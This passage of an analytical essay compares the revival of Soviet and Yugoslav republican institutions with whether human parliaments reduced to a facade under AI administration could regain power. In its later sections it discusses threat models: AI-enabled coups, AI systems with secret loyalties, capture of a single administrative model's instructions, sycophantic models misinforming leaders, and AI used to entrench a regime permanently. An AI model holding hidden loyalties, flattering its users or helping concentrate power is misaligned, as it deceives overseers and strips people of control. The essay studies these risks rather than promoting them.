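Myerson (2008) suggests one reason. A leader competing for power needs supporters who believe he will reward them once he has won. If nobody can judge him, few people will believe his promises or join him. He can recruit more supporters by organising them into a court that could bring him down, because that threat makes his promises believable.

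Schedler (2009), in *The New Institutionalism in the Study of Authoritarian Regimes*, argues more generally that a legislature or regional government with no independence is of little use to a ruler, because it cannot win anyone's cooperation or manage anything for him. Once it has a little independence, the people in it can use it against him. He adds that scholars have tended to study only one of these effects. Some find that such institutions help dictators survive on average, and others find that they give opponents openings. Both can be true, as in the Soviet Union, where the same republics kept order for decades and then helped to destroy the union.

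Rulers try to keep the benefit of these institutions and limit the risk. Schedler lists four ways in which a central government controls local leaders: terror, control of appointments, holding them responsible for results, and acting as the referee between rival factions. Moscow relied heavily on terror in the 1930s and on appointments later. By the 1970s it was also leaving republic leaders largely alone as long as they avoided trouble. In Yugoslavia, Tito acted as the referee. Some of these controls can end suddenly, for example when the referee dies or the government stops using terror.

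His account of legislatures helps to explain why the republics' parliaments changed so quickly. A ruler can give a parliament few legal powers, choose its members, or keep it divided. The Soviet party had relied mostly on choosing the members. On paper, each republic's Supreme Soviet was its highest authority, and nobody had bothered to limit its legal powers because the deputies were reliable. When voters began to choose the deputies in 1990, the parliaments already had those powers, whereas a parliament kept weak by law would have needed to change the law first.

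### What a revival needs

The worked example suggests several conditions under which a dormant institution might become a real government. Each changes either the official's payoffs or his estimate of what others will do. The table uses the invented numbers to show how much some of these conditions matter.

| Change to the example | Officials switch when the chance that most others will is above |
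|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| The republic lacks money and staff, so a successful switch is worth 1 instead of 2 | 80% |
| The centre can no longer pay loyal officials, so loyalty is worth 0 even if the centre holds | 60% |
| A legal excuse reduces the loss from a failed switch from 3 to 1 | 50% |
| A failed switch costs nothing | 33% |
| A failed switch costs nothing and the centre cannot pay | 0% |

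**Known names and borders** help officials guess whom others will follow and how far that person's authority will extend. Myerson illustrates the value of a settled claim with two people who want the same asset, worth 99. If both claim it, neither gets it and each loses 1. When neither has the better claim, the stable outcome is for each to claim it 99 percent of the time, so they nearly always clash and gain nothing on average. If they agreed to toss a coin for it, one would gain 99 and the other would be no worse off. The republics' borders settled the ownership of thousands of factories, ports and barracks in much the same way. The names of offices matter too. Waller's *Varieties of constitutional models and authoritarian political order* cites Henry Hale's finding that political cycles in post-Soviet countries depended heavily on whether the constitution created one top office or two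 competing ones.

**A legal claim that people can cite** helps a powerless institution become a real one. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists clear, public limits on rulers among the conditions economists usually set for a constitution without an outside enforcer. A legal claim also protects the people who cite it, as Yeltsin's presidency protected officers who refused the plotters' orders in August 1991.

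The republics had staffed ministries, and from 1990 they kept much of the tax they collected. This made them worth joining and left the central governments with less to offer.

Foreign recognition lets a government borrow, trade and join the United Nations, so officials have more to gain from joining that government and less reason to fear that it will disappear.

**A centre that will not or cannot punish.** In the example this makes the largest difference of any single change.

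The next table compares three republics that became governments with three bodies that did not. It adds a contested election because public votes affect expectations. For the last three bodies, "recognition" refers to the state they belonged to, and "punish" to their strongest rival.

| Condition | Estonia | Russia | Croatia | Soviet union parliament, 1991 | Yugoslav Presidency, 1991 | Guinea's assembly, 1984 |
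|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name and borders | Yes | Yes | Yes, but local Serbs rejected the borders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, disputed | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Staff who could govern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer and fewer | Hardly any | No |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little by autumn | Very little | No |
| Contested election | 1990 | 1990 and 1991 | 1990 | Partly, in 1989 | No joint election | No |
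| Foreign recognition | After the coup | In the last days of the union | After months of war | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival unwilling or unable to punish | Mostly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Became a working government | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Names, legal claims and recognition do not distinguish the institutions that gained real power from those that failed. The Soviet parliament had all three until its last weeks, yet it still failed. Recognition also came too late to explain why the republics gained power, since Estonia and Russia were making most of their own decisions before any foreign government recognised them as independent. Recognition mattered more to whether a new government lasted, as the governments of units ranked below the republics found.

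Staff, revenue and elections fit the outcomes much better. The Congress of Estonia had a popular mandate but no ministries, and it never governed, which suggests that staff matter. Croatia shows that a dormant institution can revive even when the centre fights back, though its government lost control of nearly a third of the republic for years. Kosovo's assembly had less money and no armed force when Serbia dissolved it in 1990, and its deputies could not reverse the decision.

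Six cases are too few to prove much, and five of them come from the two countries the conditions were based on. The conditions also apply to bodies that try to govern, which is harder than making a single decision. Italy's Fascist Grand Council had no revenue or elected members in July 1943, but its vote was enough to bring down Mussolini because the king was willing to act on it. The new government abolished the council soon afterwards.

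### Three bodies that stayed powerless

The Soviet Union's parliament had every legal advantage, and in March 1991 it had declared the referendum result binding on the whole country. But many of its deputies had never faced a contested election, and after the August coup its chairman was in prison. Russia withdrew its deputies in December, and on the 26th the remaining members of one chamber voted that the union no longer existed. On 17 March 1992, the anniversary of the referendum, around 200 former deputies met by candlelight at a state farm outside Moscow to try to revive the Congress of People's Deputies. They could still cite the constitution and the referendum, but they had no officials to carry out their decisions, and nobody expected anyone else to obey them.

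Yugoslavia's federal Presidency formally commanded the army. In March 1991, its refusal to declare a state of emergency was still enough to hold the army back. But when its chairman, Stjepan Mesić, ordered the troops in Croatia to return to their barracks on 11 September, the generals ignored him. Each of the Presidency's eight members answered to a different republic or province, and the chairmanship changed every year, so officers had no single person to unite behind. In October, the four members who sided with Serbia took over the Presidency's powers without the others.

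Guinea, in West Africa, is the clearest case of powerless institutions disappearing. Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled it from independence with a single party, a constitution, regular elections and a National Assembly that met twice a year. According to Meng, he died in March 1984 during emergency treatment in the United States, and the army seized power before anyone had settled the succession. The new rulers immediately disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution.

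Tanzania had similar institutions, and they survived after its founding president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985. Meng attributes the difference to named offices with real resources. Tanzania's constitution made the vice president the successor if the president died, and Nyerere rarely replaced his vice presidents, so everyone knew whom to rally around. Touré left the defence ministry without a minister for more than half of his rule, and his appointees lasted less than three years on average. In her view, an institution restrains a leader only if it gives power to particular people who could replace him.

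The leaders of the Soviet republics fit this argument well. By 1980 first secretaries had typically been in office long enough to build loyal followings in their republics, whereas in 1938 Stalin was having them shot. If the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1938, its republics might have fared more like Guinea's assembly, although their constitutions were as generous then as later. Meng counts the Soviet Union among the autocracies whose parties and legislatures did more than approve the leader's decisions.

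Who takes over also matters. Koga Sudduth, in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*, distinguishes between coups that replace a leader with another member of the same elite and coups that replace the whole elite. Parties and legislatures make the first kind less likely but have almost no effect on the second kind, which made up more than 62 percent of coups between 1946 and 2010. Plotters of the second kind usually have no place in the existing institutions and so no reason to keep them. This fits Guinea's soldiers, whereas the people who took power in most Soviet republics already had careers there and needed the republic to continue those careers.

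### Who gained

Ten of the fifteen Soviet republics entered 1992 under a head of state who had been a senior Communist Party official: Russia, Ukraine, Moldova, Estonia, Latvia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Turkmenistan and Tajikistan. So did Slovenia, Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia in Yugoslavia. Lithuania had chosen Vytautas Landsbergis, a musicologist from the national movement, but its voters returned the former Communists to power in 1992.

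When officials look for someone others will also follow, they are likely to choose a person who already holds a well-known office. In 1990 most of those people were Communists, who also knew how to run a ministry. Many of their subordinates did well too. By the summer of 1993 insiders, meaning managers and workers, held majority stakes in about two-thirds of the Russian firms that had been or were being privatised.

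The parliaments often gained much less power than the presidents. Islam Karimov ruled Uzbekistan until he died in 2016, and its parliament approved his decisions as it had once approved the party's. Russia's parliament had given Yeltsin his first base against Gorbachev. In the autumn of 1993 he dissolved it by decree, and when its leaders resisted, he sent tanks to shell the building he had defended in August 1991.

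## Could human institutions kept as a facade by AI revive in the same way?

Some recent work on AI describes a future in which parliaments and courts keep their legal powers while AI systems do nearly all the governing. Kulveit and colleagues called this process "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their scenario. People hand over one kind of work after another as AI systems become better at it than human experts. The result is an effective state with no working means of democratic participation, even though no AI system has seized power. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar scenario, set around 2049, in which people still vote but their representatives approve whatever the AI systems recommend.

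Human institutions kept as a facade by AI would have wide powers on paper but would not use them, much like the parliaments of the Soviet republics in the 1970s. They might therefore start to govern if the AI behind them lost power. Nobody appears to have tested this comparison directly, and no country is governed this way yet. Any answer has to be inferred from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and from work on AI that mostly addresses other questions.

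### Authority without ability

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses imperial China to explain how a ruler can lose power without losing office. Emperors had the right to make every final decision, but they could not read all the reports from a large territory, so they depended on the people who sorted the reports and prepared the replies.

After a major rebellion, Tang dynasty emperors needed to send military orders quickly, so they bypassed the slow civil service and used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. According to a later history, their office had become more powerful than the chancellor, the head of the civil administration. Niu uses the Ming dynasty to illustrate the power of drafting. Approving a well-written draft takes much less time than checking the documents behind it, so the person who writes the draft often decides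 the outcome.

In Niu's account, AI systems that search files, rank them and draft decisions increasingly occupy the same position. An official still signs the decision, but the system has already determined what the official knows and which options they are given.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024. Those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. This is consistent with the idea that efficient governments deal with failures internally, so the public never hears of them, but also with such governments having fewer failures. The data cannot separate the two explanations, and Niu presents the comparison only as a check on whether the first is plausible.

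The institutions Niu describes keep the right to decide but lose the ability to do the work. If the AI systems stopped, a minister might be free to give any order but have nobody who could carry it out. The Soviet republics were in nearly the opposite position. They had little freedom to decide but plenty of trained staff, who could do much the same work under new orders once the party lost control.

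Sahoo expects that ability to waste away. Experts who could foresee slow-building problems leave institutions where emergencies constantly interrupt them, and officials who hand over decisions get less practice at making them. Once skill falls below a certain level, rebuilding it is no longer worthwhile for the institution, because AI systems already do the job.

In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass that point after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest AI decisions and the rules reserve some attention for important but unexciting problems. These figures depend on Sahoo's assumed rates of decline, so they illustrate the argument but do not show how fast a real ministry would lose its skills.

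### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička doubts that a society would drift this far without serious conflict. He complains that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens matters but leave out feedback that would slow the drift. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise, and their opponents organise in turn.

People also act on expectations. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it. Fear of AI could likewise cause an upheaval before any AI system is able to govern. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

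The Soviet case partly supports him, because mass protest pushed Estonia's parliament to declare sovereignty. But the protests grew after decades of quiet, once Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed controls.

Jedlička's argument also bears more on whether AI systems would ever take over government than on whether people could take it back. Striking miners won a concession from Gorbachev in 1989 because the country needed coal and could not get it without them. If machines dug the coal, a strike would have much less effect.

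### Authority, staff, records, money and force

Of the conditions for revival, recognised authority would be the easiest to meet. A national parliament under AI administration would already belong to an internationally recognised state with known borders and a constitution. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, point out that legal standards for delegating decisions, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court still assume a human official. A judge might therefore have grounds to strike down a decision that no human had really made. But legal standing of this kind did not save the Soviet Union's central parliament.

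Trained staff would probably be the hardest condition to meet. If a parliament's ministries were a few officials signing AI-written decisions, it would resemble the unstaffed Congress of Estonia more than the elected governments of the republics. The parliament could recruit people, but they would need years to learn work that nobody around them had done recently.

Human institutions kept as a facade by AI could have better records to draw on than the Soviet republics had. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create logs as they work. It wants the United States to treat logs of government AI use as federal records. With such logs, a parliament that took back control could trace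 who had ordered what.

This assumes the logs are complete and people can follow them. Niu worries mainly that the systems also select what enters the working record. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI agents might produce legal reasoning that humans cannot understand. New officials could inherit an enormous archive and still not know why a ministry made a particular decision.

Whether a human parliament could keep tax revenue would depend on who controlled the payment systems. The Soviet republics could keep turnover tax because local tax collectors chose to obey them. An automated system might send each payment straight to a central account. A parliament could vote to keep the money, but the vote would have no effect unless someone could change where the system sent it.

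The same problem would apply to force. Forethought expects governments to use advanced AI increasingly in armies, policing and surveillance. A parliament could then enforce its laws only if the AI systems carried out its orders or if it had its own human police. Forethought's proposals include requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. Each rule would make it harder for a single leader to ignore everyone else but would not give a parliament its own forces.

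### When the staff cannot change sides

The Soviet centre depended on people who could stop obeying it, such as tax officials and army officers. A government that relied on AI systems instead might not have this problem.

Forethought argues that soldiers and officials who refuse or delay unlawful orders are an important check on governments. It cites South Korea, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. If AI systems replace such people, nobody will be left to refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime can never be sure of its human supporters but could secure permanent loyalty from AI much more easily.

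The danger may also lie in whom the AI systems obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, and that AI systems could have secret loyalties that would be hard to detect. A parliament might believe it controlled the administration and learn only in a crisis that it did not.

The earlier example of an official choosing between the centre and his republic can show roughly how much this matters. Suppose the centre falls if more than half of the administration switches sides. Suppose also that AI systems do part of the work, never switch, and are counted as part of the administration in proportion to the work they do.

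| Share of the work that AI systems do | Share of human officials who must switch |
|---|---|
| None | More than 50% |
| 20% | More than 62.5% |
| 40% | More than 83% |
| 50% or more | Impossible, even if all of them switch |

In this example, the officials can no longer bring down the centre once AI systems do half the work. Switching becomes riskier for each official before that point. When AI systems do 40 percent of the work, an official who considers switching has to count on almost every human colleague doing the same.

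In real administrations, a few engineers who can shut down a data centre may matter more than thousands of clerks. Governments that want to be able to take back control from AI might therefore care more about which jobs people hold than about how many.

The AI systems could also all switch sides at once. If a single model did most of the administration's work, anyone who gained control of its instructions could redirect the whole administration in a day. The plotters of August 1991 had to rely on many commanders, whose hesitation gave Boris Yeltsin time to organise. Under AI administration, a struggle for power might end before most people knew about it.

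Developers may be able to train AI systems to refuse some orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the passage, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

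If this training worked reliably, it would replace some of the restraint that human officials now provide. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object in *The Code Is Not the Law* that calling the document a constitution may obscure who has the power to shape AI behaviour. A company that can train a model to refuse can presumably also train it to comply, and a government that disliked the refusals could look for another model.

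AI systems that refused orders would also help human institutions less than AI systems that changed sides. The officers who refused the plotters' orders in August 1991 helped bring in a new government only because Yeltsin already had one. If AI systems refused to take part in a coup, they might save a parliament from being overthrown, but the parliament would be no better able to govern than before.

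### What could weaken AI control?

AI control could weaken in several ways, and some of them would give human institutions little chance to recover.

**A technical failure** would probably help them least. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that institutions which depend on shared models and infrastructure could fail together. A parliament might become free to govern the same day its tax offices and courts stopped working. The Soviet republics, by contrast, still had working governments when the union's budget collapsed. After a sudden failure, most people would want the AI systems back as soon as possible, so those who could repair them would have great influence over what came next.

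**Rival AI systems** could help more, provided human institutions controlled some of them. A legislature with its own systems and technical staff could check what the executive told it, and might keep working if the executive's systems failed. Forethought wants legislators and judges to have better AI tools largely for this reason. Similarly, Yugoslavia's republics were hard to overrule after 1974 partly because each had its own national bank and reserve force.

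Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues favour spreading power in a federal system with many centres, but they count advanced AI systems among those centres, alongside people, states and companies. Yugoslavia is also a warning about spreading power, because separate armed forces made it easier for the republics to resist Belgrade but also to go to war.

**A split among the people directing the systems** would be closest to what happened in 1991. *Superintelligence and Law* describes cases in which people stay in control, such as a company that tells AI agents which laws to enforce, or an authoritarian government that uses them against dissent. If those people quarreled, the weaker faction might turn to parliament for a legal claim, much as the king of Italy used the Grand Council's vote to dismiss Mussolini in 1943. Parliament could then ask for something in return, such as control of the budget,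 but it would struggle to make the winner keep the bargain, as Russia's parliament did in 1993.

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario there might be no such faction, because humans gradually lose all power. A revival would then depend on disagreement between AI systems, and we can learn very little about that from the Soviet and Yugoslav cases.

Poor information could make any of these problems worse. Niu points to research showing that language models often agree with a user even when the user is wrong, because developers train them on human ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. Leaders who relied on such systems might be as badly informed as the communist leaders who received inflated production reports. They could then misjudge a crisis, but this would help a parliament only if the parliament could act while they were confused.

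### Could AI make the arrangement permanent?

A government that wanted to prevent any revival might be able to use AI to do it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could try to make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. It would build an advanced AI system whose goal was to enforce the constitution.
2. It would give that system the means to do so, for example by making every military and police system obey the constitution.
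3. It would store copies of the system in several places, so that no single accident could destroy it.
4. It would reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goal.

The essay compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution. It also describes a hypothetical 1950s in which Stalin copies his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a regime would have had no Gorbachev and no officers who wondered whether to obey.

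The death of leaders seems to have mattered. In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and life in China became more normal after Mao Zedong's. In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan attributed the Soviet collapse to a generation of half-hearted leaders who were not ruthless enough to keep power.

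Leaders' reluctance to use force does not fully explain the breakups. The August 1991 plotters were willing to use it but could not get enough officers to do so, and Slobodan Milošević's readiness to fight did not hold Yugoslavia together. Still, Gorbachev's restraint gave the republics time to organise, and leaders who never died or changed their minds might not have given them that time.

The argument for permanence holds only if the designers can give an AI system exactly the goal they intend and confirm many years later that it still has that goal. If they made a mistake at the start, copying and checking would preserve it. The regime would also need to be safe from foreign rivals. Forethought's essay makes a reasonable case that such a system is possible, but nobody has built one.

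A less complete system could still make revival much harder. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct attempts to reform the law. The Soviet republics gained power partly through acts that broke union law, such as withholding taxes. Software that blocked every unlawful payment would have prevented much of this.

The same methods could in principle protect human institutions. If a constitution gave parliament real control over taxes and the army, an AI system that enforced it faithfully would stop a leader from taking that control away. Because these methods would preserve whatever arrangement was in place, permanence would be especially dangerous if it came after people had already lost power.

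Sienicki and Sienicki use "permanent disempowerment" only for the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not qualify, they argue, because people may still have effective rights to decide, ways to replace the AI systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Whether parliaments and courts could revise it would depend on what remained of them behind the facade.

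### A way back or a way to keep people quiet?

One reason for hope is that governments could preserve human ability on purpose. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that deal with long-term problems, and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions themselves. The rule is justified because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it, even if they wouldn't decide better than AI systems. Niu wants to add friction to approval. Officials could see what evidence a system had shown them and what it had left out, and could formally object before signing.

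These measures would take time and money every year for a benefit that might never come. Sahoo accepts this to keep people able to govern. Forethought is more worried that a democracy that adopted AI too slowly could fall behind its foreign rivals, so it prefers safeguards that do not slow adoption much.

Human staff who worked more slowly than AI systems would also be an obvious target for budget cuts. Some Soviet officials questioned the need for the republics even though the economic case against them was far weaker.

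On a pessimistic view, formal institutions would mainly help whoever controlled the AI. Regular elections and parliamentary debates might persuade people that nothing important had changed, so they would not organise while they still could. Public rituals can also discourage resistance when people know the rituals are false. Niu retells the story of Zhao Gao, a Qin dynasty chancellor who brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept silent and some said it was a deer. He later had the last group prosecuted, and the rest were terrified of him.

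*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models governments that make AI decisions easier to review by using fixed criteria and repeatable procedures. At first this improves documentation and deters obvious abuse. Later the gains level off, and insiders learn how to get what they want approved. A new government inherits both the procedures and the knowledge of how to exploit them. The paper predicts that after a change of power, such governments will take more actions that pass every check but provoke public dispute. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a faction could also use the records and procedures a parliament would need for a revival, if it got to them first.

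Both answers could be true of the same institution, as they were of the Soviet republics. But the republics could turn against Moscow because their officials had been doing real work all along. A parliament under AI administration would need control over at least some money and force, and people who still did some of the work themselves. Without these, its elections and legal titles would probably do more to reassure the public than to help anyone recover power.

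A government could find out fairly easily how much its staff could still do on their own by requiring a tax office or a court to work without AI for a few weeks each year.
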